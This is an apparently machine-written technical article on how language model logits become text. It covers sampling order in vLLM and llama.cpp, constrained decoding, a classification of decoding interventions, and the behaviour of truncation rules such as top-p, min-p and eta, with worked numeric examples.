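# From Logits to Text: Sampling, Constraints and Output Processing in Language Models

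## How logits become text

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Most chatbots, coding agents and translation services use these estimates to produce text one small piece at a time. The model scores every candidate for the next piece, a separate procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats with that piece added to the text. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. Diffusion language models instead draft many positions at once and then revise them.

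The model's scores are called logits, and the output stage is everything that happens between them and the delivered text. Users know some parts of this stage by name, such as the temperature setting, but few see others, such as lists of forbidden words or filters that hold back a reply. Two companies can run the same model on the same prompt and deliver different text because their output stages differ.

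### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Its vocabulary is a fixed set of tokens, each with an ID number. In an example from Modular's *How does LLM inference work*, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 splits "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." into ten tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Most include the space before the word. "The" at the start of the sentence has the ID 976, while " the" in the middle has the ID 290, so they get separate scores. A developer who wants to ban or favour a word has to find all of its variants.

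From the tokens so far, the network computes hidden states, the long lists of numbers in which it represents the text internally. Its last layer turns the hidden state at the final position into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit changes nothing. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is always about 2.72 times as likely. No finite logit gives a probability of exactly zero, so a program forbids a token by setting its logit to minus infinity. A list of tokens to forbid in this way is called a mask.

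Suppose a vocabulary has only five tokens, A to E, with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to about 85.8. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.636, 0.234, 0.086, 0.032 and 0.012. This is the base distribution, the next-token probabilities that softmax gives when the logits have not been modified. Real vocabularies have tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

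The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) base their survey of generation methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, on this product. Because the probabilities multiply, the most likely first token may not begin the most likely text. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.636 and token B has 0.234, and the most likely next token has a probability of 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. The best two-token text that starts with A then has a probability of 0.636 × 0.3, or 0.191, and the best one that starts with B has 0.234 × 0.9, or 0.211. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, would choose A and miss the more likely text, so Welleck and colleagues treat it as only an approximate search for the most probable sequence.

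### The loop, and where the output stage begins

vLLM is open-source software that runs language models for many users at once. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, follows a request through it. The first pass through the network covers the whole prompt and ends with logits for the position after the last prompt token. The sampler, the procedure that turns logits into one chosen token, picks a token, and the engine appends it to the request and checks whether to stop. If not, the network runs again. This time it has to process only the newest token, because the engine has stored its intermediate results for the earlier ones. A reply of 500 tokens normally takes 500 rounds of logits and 500 choices.

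Other ways of changing a model's behaviour act before the logits are computed. Training changes the network's learned parameters, called weights. Prompting changes the input, and activation editing changes the hidden states while the network is running. The output stage starts from the finished logit vector and changes none of these.

llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, divides its options in roughly the same way. The manual page for Debian's *llama-server* lists adapters (small add-on sets of trained weights) and control vectors (directions added to the hidden states) under general parameters, and temperature, logit bias and grammars under sampling.

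The boundary between the network and the sampler is sharp for a single step but less so over a whole reply, because each chosen token enters the context from which the network computes the next logits. If a ban removes token A and the sampler picks B, the network processes B just as it would if B had been chosen without the ban, and every later logit can change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) points out that small changes in wording or layout can flip a model's answer when it lies near a decision boundary. The paper's point is about prompts, but sampled tokens enter the context in the same way as the user's, so an intervention on one token can redirect a paragraph without changing the model's weights.

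### One step in two servers

A typical server adjusts individual scores, masks forbidden tokens, applies the temperature, removes unlikely tokens and then draws a token. vLLM and llama.cpp depart from this sequence in different places. The table is based on vLLM's June 2026 documentation, llama.cpp's August 2026 manual and Debian's copy of the llama.cpp source file *sampling.cpp* as of January 2026. It leaves out a few llama.cpp rules that are off by default.

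| Order | vLLM | llama.cpp, default order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammar mask | Logit bias |
| 2 | Allowed tokens, banned words | Repetition penalties |
| 3 | Minimum length, logit bias | Top-k, top-p, min-p |
| 4 | Repetition penalties | Temperature |
| 5 | Temperature | Draw |
| 6 | Min-p, then top-k and top-p | Grammar check, with a second draw if the token fails |
| 7 | Draw | |

A logit bias adds a fixed amount to a chosen token's score, and a repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A server can mask tokens before or after these steps with the same result, since minus infinity plus any finite number is still minus infinity. The server divides all logits by the temperature before softmax, so a temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between them and flattens the distribution. Top-k, top-p and min-p are truncation rules, which remove unlikely tokens by different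 criteria. To draw a token, a program can lay the surviving probabilities end to end and see where a random number between 0 and 1 falls. In the base distribution above, A covers 0 to 0.636 and B covers 0.636 to 0.870, so 0.7 selects B.

The difference that most affects ordinary text is whether temperature is applied before or after top-p. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and the server then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With the five example tokens, top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 2, applying top-p first keeps three tokens, because A and B total only 0.870 and C brings the total to 0.957. If temperature is applied first, the logits become 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, with probabilities of 0.429, 0.260, 0.158, 0.096 and 0.058. The first three tokens then total only 0.846, so top-p also keeps D.

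| Token | Logit | Base distribution | Top-p 0.9, then temperature 2 | Temperature 2, then top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.636 | 0.506 | 0.455 |
| B | 3 | 0.234 | 0.307 | 0.276 |
| C | 2 | 0.086 | 0.186 | 0.167 |
| D | 1 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.102 |
| E | 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 0 |

With identical settings, then, vLLM produces D about once in ten draws and llama.cpp never does. Users can rearrange most of llama.cpp's sampling chain with a single option. Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* on samplers also warns that the order of the steps affects the final distribution. Top-k and temperature, however, can be applied in either order, because top-k keeps a fixed number of top-ranked tokens and temperature never changes the ranking.

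A second difference involves grammars, which are formal descriptions of the permitted output, such as valid JSON. The server uses the grammar to work out a mask at each step. In the vLLM code that *vLLM V1 GPUModelRunner Deep Dive* reproduces, the engine applies this mask before it calls the sampler. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same order in the version of vLLM for its own AI chips, where tool calls (structured requests from the model to another program) use the same mechanism.

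llama.cpp draws first, unless the calling program asks for the grammar to come first. It then tests the single chosen token against the grammar. If the token fails, the program goes back to the original logits, masks them and runs the whole chain again. The method returned to the code in December 2025 through a change by ggerganov (2025), in *common : restore grammar-based rejection sampling*. Testing one token is cheaper than testing the whole vocabulary, and without truncation the two methods give exactly the same probabilities.

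With truncation, the two methods give slightly different results. In the five-token example, with temperature 1, top-p 0.9 and a grammar that forbids A, a server that masks first keeps B, C and D, and draws D 9.0% of the time. llama.cpp first draws among A, B and C. Only if it draws A, which happens 66.5% of the time, does it mask A and draw again among B, C and D, so it outputs D 6.0% of the time. Both methods produce output that satisfies the grammar, so checking validity alone would not reveal the difference.

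### Defaults, shortcuts and reported probabilities

By default, llama.cpp modifies the base distribution before sampling. Its Debian manual lists a default temperature of 0.8, top-k of 40, top-p of 0.95 and min-p of 0.05. Applied to the five tokens, these settings eliminate D and E and raise A's probability from 0.636 to 0.731. Sampling from the base distribution requires setting the temperature to 1, top-k to 0, top-p to 1 and min-p to 0, and leaving the penalties and biases off.

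Some options disable others. One is mirostat, a sampler that adjusts itself to keep the text near a chosen level of unpredictability. According to the llama.cpp manual, top-k, top-p and one other truncation rule have no effect while mirostat is on. In the January source code in Debian, the chain built with mirostat on also leaves out min-p and the repetition penalties. The numbered list of steps in vLLM's documentation omits one that is in the code, which runs after the penalties and edits the logits to enforce a "thinking budget", a cap on how much a model may reason before it answers. An auditor who needs the exact order should read the code for the version in use.

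A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so vLLM treats any value below 0.00001 as a request for greedy decoding. Temperature and truncation then don't affect the result, because neither can change which token ranks first. vLLM still applies masks, biases and penalties, which can change the top token.

Many servers return log-probabilities, the logarithms of token probabilities, alongside the text, but these may not reflect the probabilities the sampler used. By default, vLLM computes them from the logits as they reach the sampler, after any grammar mask but before the lists of allowed and banned tokens, the biases, the penalties and the temperature. Its previous engine used the logits after penalties and temperature. In the example with temperature 2 followed by top-p, the sampler draws D with a probability of 0.102, but the server reports a log-probability of −3.45, which corresponds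 to a probability of 0.032. This is the model's own estimate, since no grammar is in force. Someone checking whether the sampler draws tokens at the right rates needs the processed value, which vLLM can return instead.

### From the chosen token to the delivered text

Sampling gives the server a token ID. Before converting it to text, the engine runs the stopping tests that need only IDs. According to Gordic, it stops generating when the request reaches its length limit, when the model produces the special token that marks the end of a sequence, or when the new token is on the user's list of stop tokens.

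A stop string is a phrase at which the user wants the reply to end. Because the phrase can span several tokens, vLLM's output processor converts new token IDs into characters before looking for it. If it finds the phrase, it has the engine abort the request. The server removes the stop string from the reply but leaves the ID of a stop token in the output. vLLM therefore checks for stops both before and after converting IDs to characters. *Life of a Request in vLLM V1* places the two checks in different processes, with the engine checking for stop conditions and a separate, user-facing process turning IDs into text and streaming it.

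The remaining steps depend more on the product than on the inference engine. A parser may separate the model's reasoning from its answer or pick out a tool call. An output classifier, a model that judges generated text, may stop or replace the reply. Then the text goes to the user or another program, either whole or in chunks as the engine produces it.

Editing a reply after the model has generated it cannot change the logits behind it, which the network has already computed, but it can affect the next reply. Most chat products send the earlier conversation back as part of the new prompt. If the application stored the edited version, the model continues from words that its sampler never chose.

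## How the interventions can be classified

Surveys of the methods that act between logits and delivered text sort them in incompatible ways. In Self Defense, for example, a model drafts a reply, and then the same model or another one judges whether the draft is harmful. If it is, the user gets a refusal instead. Two surveys describe this method accurately but put it in different categories. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li et al., 2026) classifies it as an input-level method because it is a form of prompting over several turns. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li et al., 2025) classifies it as a post-decoding method because it checks text the model has already generated.

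### Five published schemes

In their survey, Welleck and colleagues sort the interventions into three classes. Token-level generation adjusts or searches the model's next-token probabilities. Meta-generation covers programs that call a generator as a component, for example to draft several answers and pick one, and these can treat the model as a black box. Efficient generation covers ways of saving tokens or time. The first two classes differ in the unit they work on, but the third is defined by its purpose, so some methods fit two classes, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The survey has no heading for output filters or for watermarks, the statistical patterns that let a key holder detect generated text.

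Pan and colleagues classify interventions as pre-decoding, in-decoding or post-decoding. They cover training-free alignment, meaning ways to make a model safer or more useful without changing its weights, so their scheme has no class for ordinary temperature settings or speed-ups. The in-decoding class includes changes to both hidden states and logits, although someone who can edit logits often cannot edit hidden states.

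Si and colleagues divide methods into input, internal and output levels. They further divide the output level into guided decoding (adding an explicit objective to the choice of tokens), contrastive decoding (comparing two sets of logits) and iterative rewriting (revising a draft). They also state that output-level methods need access to logits and so work only on models with open weights. That is too strict for rewriting, since a program can revise a finished draft using only its text. They discuss watermarks only as something that other methods might damage.

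*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) sorts decoding methods into three classes, contrastive, guided and parallel, and leaves temperature, top-k and top-p to a chapter of preliminaries. The guided class covers any function that adjusts the model's distribution under some condition, so it includes both reward-augmented decoding, which makes high-scoring tokens more likely, and DOMINO, which enforces a grammar. That difference matters to a developer whose program crashes on invalid JSON. The classes also overlap, since speculative contrastive decoding is both contrastive and parallel.

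*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) has the broadest grouping. It puts prompts, guardrails (checks on inputs and outputs) and decoding into one tier of "external controls", separate from manipulation of the model's internals and from systems of several agents. It describes this tier as black-box and suitable for models that customers can reach only through an API (the interface that outside programs use). This is right for guardrails that read text, but many decoding methods need the full set of logits, and Welleck and colleagues point out that APIs increasingly withhold next-token distributions, partly for security. The provider then runs the token-level method, and the customer can only change settings such as temperature.

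### Six questions

Much of the disagreement comes from giving each method a single label. Recording several properties separately avoids this, and six questions are enough to tell the main families apart.

Interventions can be classified by whether they change the logits, the draw, a partial text or a finished one. Research on watermarks depends on the distinction between logits and draw. *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes watermarks added in training, in logit generation and in token sampling, and *From Trade-off to Synergy* (2025) uses only the last two categories. A typical logit watermark uses a key to pick a "green" part of the vocabulary and adds a bias to those tokens. A sampling watermark leaves the logits unchanged and alters how the program draws from them, so an auditor who inspects only the logits will miss it.

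Interventions can be classified by **the information they use**. The main kinds are fixed numbers, the text so far, a formal rule, other logits, a reward (a number that rates a text) and a secret key. This determines what else the operator must supply and maintain. A table of token-level methods by Welleck and colleagues lists no outside component for temperature or top-k, one extra model for contrastive decoding and two for DExperts, which compares a model trained on wanted text with one trained on unwanted text.

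**Does it preserve the base distribution, reweight it or forbid parts of it?** Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, provide the mathematics for a single step. They treat a decoder as choosing a distribution q over tokens that maximises

Σᵥ q(v) s(v) − λ Ω(q), with q in C

Here s(v) is the logit of token v, Ω is a penalty on the shape of the distribution, and λ is the weight of that penalty. C is the set of permitted distributions, such as those that give zero probability to tokens outside a list. With no penalty, all the probability goes to the top token, which is greedy decoding.

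Suppose instead that Ω is Σ q log q, the negative entropy, which is lowest when the probability is spread evenly. At the optimum, s(v) − λ(log q(v) + 1) must have the same value for every token, because otherwise moving a little probability from one token to another would raise the total. Solving for q gives

q(v) ∝ exp(s(v)/λ)

This is softmax at temperature λ, which gives the base distribution at λ = 1. Top-k and top-p keep the same penalty, which reweights tokens, and shrink the constraint set C to forbid some of them.

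Other penalties can do both. If Ω is the sum of the squared probabilities, the rule is called sparsemax. For the five tokens with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and λ = 1, the optimum gives A a probability of 0.75, B 0.25 and the other three 0, even though C permits all five. It is therefore safer to classify a rule by the probabilities it produces than by how it is written.

*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a library that lets developers choose the permitted tokens, the penalties and the solver separately. The formula still takes C as given, so it does not explain how top-p selects the tokens to keep. It also does not cover filters that reject a finished reply.

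Engineers sometimes need only a coarser distinction. vLLM's *logits processors* documentation classifies steps by whether they can change which token has the highest logit. Under greedy decoding, a server can in principle skip steps that can't change it, such as truncation, but must run those that can, such as one that forces a reply to end after a certain number of tokens.

| Family | In one line | Acts on | Uses | Effect on the base distribution |
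|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Divides all logits by one number | Logits | Fixed number | Reweights |
| Truncation rules | Remove unlikely tokens before the draw | Logits | Fixed thresholds; sometimes text so far | Forbids, then rescales the rest |
| Logit biases and bans | Raise, lower or block chosen tokens | Logits | Fixed list | Reweights or forbids |
| Repetition penalties | Lower tokens that have already appeared | Logits | Text so far | Reweights |
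| Constrained decoding | Permits only tokens that fit a format | Logits | Formal rule and text so far | Forbids |
| Contrastive decoding | Favours tokens that one set of logits rates above another | Logits | Other logits | Reweights, often with truncation |
| Reward-guided decoding | Favours continuations with a high reward | Logits or partial text | Reward | Reweights, sometimes with truncation |
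| Best-of-N | Generates N replies and keeps the best | Finished text | Reward | Reweights whole replies |
| Watermarks | Leave a pattern that a key holder can detect | Logits or draw | Secret key | Reweights, or preserves on average over keys |
| Speculative decoding | Lets a small model draft for a large one | Draw | Other logits | Preserves, in its exact form |
| Parsing and repair | Extracts fields or tool calls and may fix errors | Partial or finished text | Formal rule | Leaves draws alone, changes what is delivered |
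| Output classifiers | Stop or replace unwanted text | Partial or finished text | Classifier score | Forbids whole replies |
| Rewriting | Replaces a draft with a revised version | Finished text | The draft, often a second model | Replaces the reply |

Interventions can be classified by what they guarantee, meaning the properties that hold whatever logits the network produces. Constrained decoding can guarantee that a completed reply is valid JSON, though the values in it may be wrong. A negative bias makes a word less likely but doesn't rule it out.

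Interventions can be classified by the access they need. Some need only the text, some need a setting that the provider offers, and others need the logits at every step or even the hidden states. The same method can require different access for different users. A customer can use constrained decoding through a setting if the provider has built it in, but needs the logits to build it independently.

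Interventions can be classified by how many additional network passes they need and how much memory and delay they add. According to Si and colleagues, guided decoding adds relatively little delay, while contrastive decoding and rewriting require much more computation because they need several decoding passes. However, guided decoding can also require much more computation when it calls a large reward model for many candidates.

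| Family | Guarantee | Access | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Token ranking stays the same | Setting | Almost none |
| Truncation rules | No draw from outside the kept set | Setting | Small |
| Logit biases and bans | A ban excludes the listed tokens; a bias guarantees nothing | Setting | Almost none |
| Repetition penalties | None | Setting | Small |
| Constrained decoding | A completed reply fits the format | Setting, or logits | Computing the mask |
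| Contrastive decoding | None | Logits, sometimes hidden states | Often a second pass per token |
| Reward-guided decoding | None | Usually logits | Many reward calls |
| Best-of-N | No reply becomes more than N times as likely | Text | N replies and N scores |
| Watermarks | A controlled false-alarm rate, under the test's assumptions | Logits or draw | Usually small |
| Speculative decoding | The large model's own distribution, if acceptance is exact | Both models' probabilities | Memory and computation, in exchange for speed |
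| Parsing and repair | Accepted output has the right form | Text | Small |
| Output classifiers | None, since the classifier makes errors | Text | A classifier call, and delay if the reply has to wait |
| Rewriting | None | Text | Another generation |

### Methods that cross the boundaries

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) converts the hidden state of an earlier layer into a second set of logits and contrasts these with the logits from a later layer. Si and colleagues place it at the output level, and Wang and colleagues call it layer-wise contrastive decoding. Both descriptions fit, since DoLa edits only the logits and leaves the network's own computation unchanged. Neither label indicates that DoLa needs access to hidden states, so a server that exposes only final logits can support contrastive decoding with two models but not DoLa.

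PPLM, the Plug and Play Language Model, uses classifiers for attributes such as topic or sentiment to change hidden states during decoding, and the network computes new logits from the altered states. Wang and colleagues classify it as guided decoding, even though they have a separate class for manipulating hidden states. Because PPLM acts before the logits exist, it belongs with activation editing, outside the output stage.

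FUDGE also predicts whether the text will have a desired attribute, but it applies the prediction to the logits, so it falls inside the stage. Someone choosing a way to control style may reasonably group the two methods together, but only FUDGE works for an engineer who can modify just the sampler.

Prefilled answers are harder to classify. If an operator who wants JSON writes the opening brace of the reply before the model starts, this looks like prompting, because the brace is part of the input. But a grammar that permits only that brace as the first token produces the same context, so the network computes the same logits for the next position. The computation can also be the same, since a constrained decoder can accept a token without running the network when only one is allowed, as Welleck and colleagues explain.

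Pan and colleagues classify PRETTY, which adds task-related markers to the input prefix, as pre-decoding, and ETA, which can add a prefix after a safety check, as post-decoding. A workable convention is to treat a prefix as prompting if someone fixes it before generation, and as an output intervention if a rule inserts it during generation. For a fixed opening such as the brace, though, the choice of label is arbitrary.

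With best-of-N, the answer to the third question depends on whether the unit is a token or a whole reply. Each token is drawn from an unchanged distribution, but the distribution of delivered replies shifts. In the five-token example, suppose each reply is a single token, and the program draws two replies and keeps the one with the higher reward. If the reward ranks D first, D is delivered 6.2% of the time instead of 3.2%. If it ranks E last, E is delivered only when both draws produce it, about once in 7,400 replies instead of once in 86. The method changes the probabilities of whole replies but doesn't rule out any that the model could have produced.

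Choosing among several generated candidates clearly belongs to the output stage when the program picks one of them. But universal self-consistency, which Welleck and colleagues list among methods that generate candidates in parallel, gives all the candidates to a model, which writes the final answer. Selection then takes a new prompt and a new generation, so the method can reasonably be classified either as output processing or as another round of generation.

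Truncation can also take place during training. In reinforcement learning, a sampler generates text from the model, and a trainer updates the model's weights using the reward for that text. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes a mismatch that arises if the sampler truncates while the trainer computes probabilities from the full softmax. In the five-token example with top-p at 0.9, the sampler draws A with a probability of 0.665 and never draws D, but the trainer assigns them probabilities of 0.636 and 0.032. One remedy is to apply the sampler's mask inside the trainer's softmax. The paper's experiments avoid the problem by turning truncation off. NLPO, an earlier method from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), makes the mask part of the training algorithm. It takes a top-p mask from a copy of the model that the trainer updates only at intervals.

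When the model generates its practice text, the truncation rule acts as it would in a chatbot, so the first three questions have the same answers. Those answers don't carry over to the trainer's copy of the mask, because the trainer uses it to compute an update and not to draw tokens. The rule can also keep influencing the model through the updated weights after the operator has switched truncation off. The six questions don't cover this effect, so an auditor who wants to explain a model's base distribution also needs to know the sampling settings used in its training.

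## Choosing a temperature and a truncation rule

### Why the most probable text is often poor

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because it commits to one token at a time. Beam search keeps b partial texts, extends each by every possible next token, and keeps the b extensions with the highest total probability. In the earlier two-token example, a beam of two would find the more likely text, which starts with B.

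In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) tested whether better search gives better text. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from the same year, continue 5,000 openings of web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, the model's average uncertainty about each token of a text. A perplexity of 12 means the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

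| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive texts | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Unmodified sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
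| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Beam search did find very probable text. Its perplexity of 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of about 68% per token, compared with 8% for the human text. The problem is therefore the goal of maximizing probability, not the search. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of another repetition, which explains why greedy decoding so rarely escapes a loop. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing regularly includes tokens to which a model assigns low probability.

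There is also a statistical reason. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) illustrates it with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. In 20 flips, the most likely sequence is all heads, but its probability is only 0.08%. Sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads are individually less likely, but together they make up 53% of outcomes. The most likely sequence is therefore very unlike what the coin usually produces, and the same can be true of text.

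Beam search has performed better on tasks where the input largely determines the output, such as translation. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) reports less repetition with larger beams in German-to-English translation. Holtzman and colleagues saw the same trend in open-ended text, but mostly because wider beams produced shorter continuations. With a beam of 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately.

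Text from unmodified sampling rarely looped, but its perplexity was nearly twice that of human text, and much of it was incoherent. Temperature and truncation are two ways to get output that falls between repetition and incoherence.

### What temperature can and cannot do

With temperature T, the softmax formula becomes

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u)/T)

If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, that token is 2.72 times as likely as the other at T = 1, 7.39 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 1.65 times as likely at T = 2. Replies from real servers can vary even at T = 0.

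The five-token example with logits 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 leaves out the main difficulty, the long tail of unsuitable tokens in a real vocabulary. Suppose we add 50,000 tokens with a logit of −10 each. At T = 1, each has a probability of about one in two million, but together they account for 2.6% of draws. If every step had this distribution, a 200-token passage would contain about five tokens from the tail.

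Lowering T to 0.7 cuts the tail's share to less than 0.01%, but it also raises A from 0.62 to 0.76, which reduces variety among the good tokens. Raising T to 2 gives the tail 95% of the draws. A truncation rule lets an operator treat the good and bad tokens separately, which temperature alone can't do.

### The rules by formula

Truncation rules differ in which tokens they keep. Below, p(v) is the probability of token v, p_max is the highest token probability, and h = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) is the entropy, or the average surprisal of a sampled token.

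| Rule | Which tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most likely |
| Top-p | The smallest group of most likely tokens with a total of at least p |
| Locally typical | As top-p, but taking tokens in order of how close −ln p(v) is to h |
| Epsilon | Those with p(v) > ε |
| Eta | Those with p(v) > min(ε, √ε · e⁻ʰ) |
| Min-p | Those with p(v) ≥ m · p_max |
| Top-nσ | Those with z(v) ≥ z_max − nσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the logits |
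| Mirostat (version 2) | Those with −log₂ p(v) ≤ μ, where μ changes after every draw |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whatever the shape of the distribution. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p because a small k excludes reasonable tokens when there are hundreds of them, while a large k includes bad ones when only two or three are reasonable. Locally typical sampling can drop even the most likely token, because it favors tokens whose surprise, −ln p(v), is closest to the entropy, which is the average surprise. In the five-token example, the entropy is 1.00, and the surprise is 0.45 for A and 1.45 for B. B is slightly closer to the entropy, so with a target total probability of 0.2 the rule keeps only B.

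Epsilon sampling applies the same probability threshold at every step. This fails after a word such as "The", which thousands of words can follow. If 3,000 words are equally likely, each has a probability of about 0.00033, and a threshold of 0.0009 would remove all of them. Eta sampling lowers the threshold as entropy rises. In this example, the entropy h is about 8, so the threshold falls to about 0.00001 and eta sampling keeps all 3,000 words.

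Mirostat, from Basu and colleagues, is the only one of these rules that carries a value over from one token to the next. The user sets a target surprise S*, in bits, and a step size r. After drawing a token with surprise S, the program updates its limit on surprise, μ, with μ ← μ − r(S − S*). With S* = 3, r = 0.1 and μ at 6, the rule keeps A to D. Drawing the predictable A raises the limit to about 6.2, which allows more surprise in the next draw, while drawing D lowers it to about 5.8.

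The next table shows the other rules applied to the five tokens, with temperature before truncation, as in vLLM. The last column adds the tail of 50,000 tokens.

| Rule and setting | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 2 with the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | A–C | A–C | A–C |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | A–C | A–D | A–E and about 44,700 tail tokens |
| Locally typical, p = 0.9 | A–C | A–D | About 47,300 tail tokens, none of A–E |
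| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | A–E | A–E | A–E |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | A–E | A–E | Everything |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | A–C | A–E | A–E |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | A, B | A, B | A |

A perfectly flat tail is artificial, but it shows what separates the rules at high temperature. Top-p has to collect 90% of the probability, and when the tail holds most of it, the rule must reach into the tail. Min-p compares each token only with the best one. Taking logarithms of its condition gives

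z_max − z(v) ≤ T · ln(1/m)

so min-p is a limit on how far a token's logit may fall below the top. At m = 0.1 the limit is 2.3 when T = 1 and 4.6 when T = 2, however many tokens lie below it. Contrastive decoding had already used this threshold as one part of a larger method.

Temperature never changes the set of tokens that top-nσ keeps, because dividing all logits by T divides σ and the gaps between logits by the same factor. The rule's weakness is that σ depends on the whole vocabulary. Adding the flat tail cuts σ from 1.41 to 0.12, and the rule then removes B, even though the gap between A and B hasn't changed. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues) makes this objection and proposes a rule based on the leading candidates instead. It also describes top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. For top-k, that can only refer to the quality of the text, since temperature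 doesn't change which tokens are kept.

### Two explanations of why truncation helps

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, start from how training penalises mistakes. The training loss for a token is −ln p(v), which goes to infinity if the model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs. A model therefore hedges by giving every token a little. They describe the result as a mixture:

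P_model = λ · P_true + (1 − λ) · Q

Here Q is nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Truncation is meant to undo the mixing by recovering the tokens that have nonzero probability under P_true.

The model can be used to test truncation rules. If λ is at least 0.8 and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a token that gets all its probability from Q can have a probability of at most about 0.2/50,000, or 0.000004. Any token well above that must be a real possibility. But top-p at 0.95 can remove a token with a probability of 4% because more likely tokens already add up to 95%. After "Donald", GPT-2 Large gave "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p removed every other token.

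Hewitt and colleagues designed eta sampling to avoid this. They tuned each method separately on MAUVE, an automatic score for how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. On GPT-2 XL, the largest model they tried, using any truncation rule affected the score far more than the choice of rule did. Unmodified sampling scored 0.882, and the four truncation rules they compared all scored between 0.939 and 0.944.

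Other tests did show differences. When human judges compared the ends of long documents, they preferred eta to top-p by 53% to 40%. In prompts that already contained a repeated phrase, GPT-2 Large kept repeating it 47% of the time with top-p, 26% with eta and 23% with epsilon. But when a prompt listed countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct next capital, while epsilon and eta also allowed other continuations. Top-p may therefore suit someone who wants facts, despite its theoretical flaws.

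Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the weakest part of the account is its assumption that the model hedges less when entropy is high. Eta's adjustable threshold depends on this assumption. Raising the temperature increases entropy regardless of how good the tail is, which is why eta keeps all 50,005 tokens in the table above.

Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, locate the error in the output layer. The layer computes the logits as z = Wx, where x is a hidden state of perhaps a few thousand numbers and W has one row for each token. With far more tokens than numbers in x, most patterns of logits are out of reach. For a given W, the x that minimises the training loss satisfies

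Wᵀp = Wᵀp*

where p is the model's distribution and p* the true one. The model can match p* only on as many averages as x has numbers.

Suppose that x is a single number and W has the entries 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Then p only has to match p* on the average of these entries, weighted by token probability. That average is 3.452 for the base distribution of the five tokens, but also for a true distribution of 45.2% A and 54.8% B. If the latter were the true distribution, the model's best fit would still be the base distribution, which gives C, D and E a total of 13%, and more training would not remove the error.

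A threshold can exclude such impossible tokens if the model's errors are small enough, but it also excludes some good ones. In the toy case, a true distribution of 86.3% A and 13.7% E also fits, even though the model gives E only 1.2%. Finlayson and colleagues therefore tested tokens with the equations instead. No distribution without A could have an average above 3, so A must be possible. Their experimental sampler can keep an unlikely token if the equations prove that its true probability is above zero. It did better than threshold rules when both ran close to greedy decoding.

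The two explanations are compatible, since a model can hedge and also have a restricted output layer. They differ on whether probability alone identifies the bad tokens. Both assume that the model should match the distribution of its training text. That assumption fits GPT-2 better than a chatbot, which is later trained to depart from that distribution.

### The dispute over min-p

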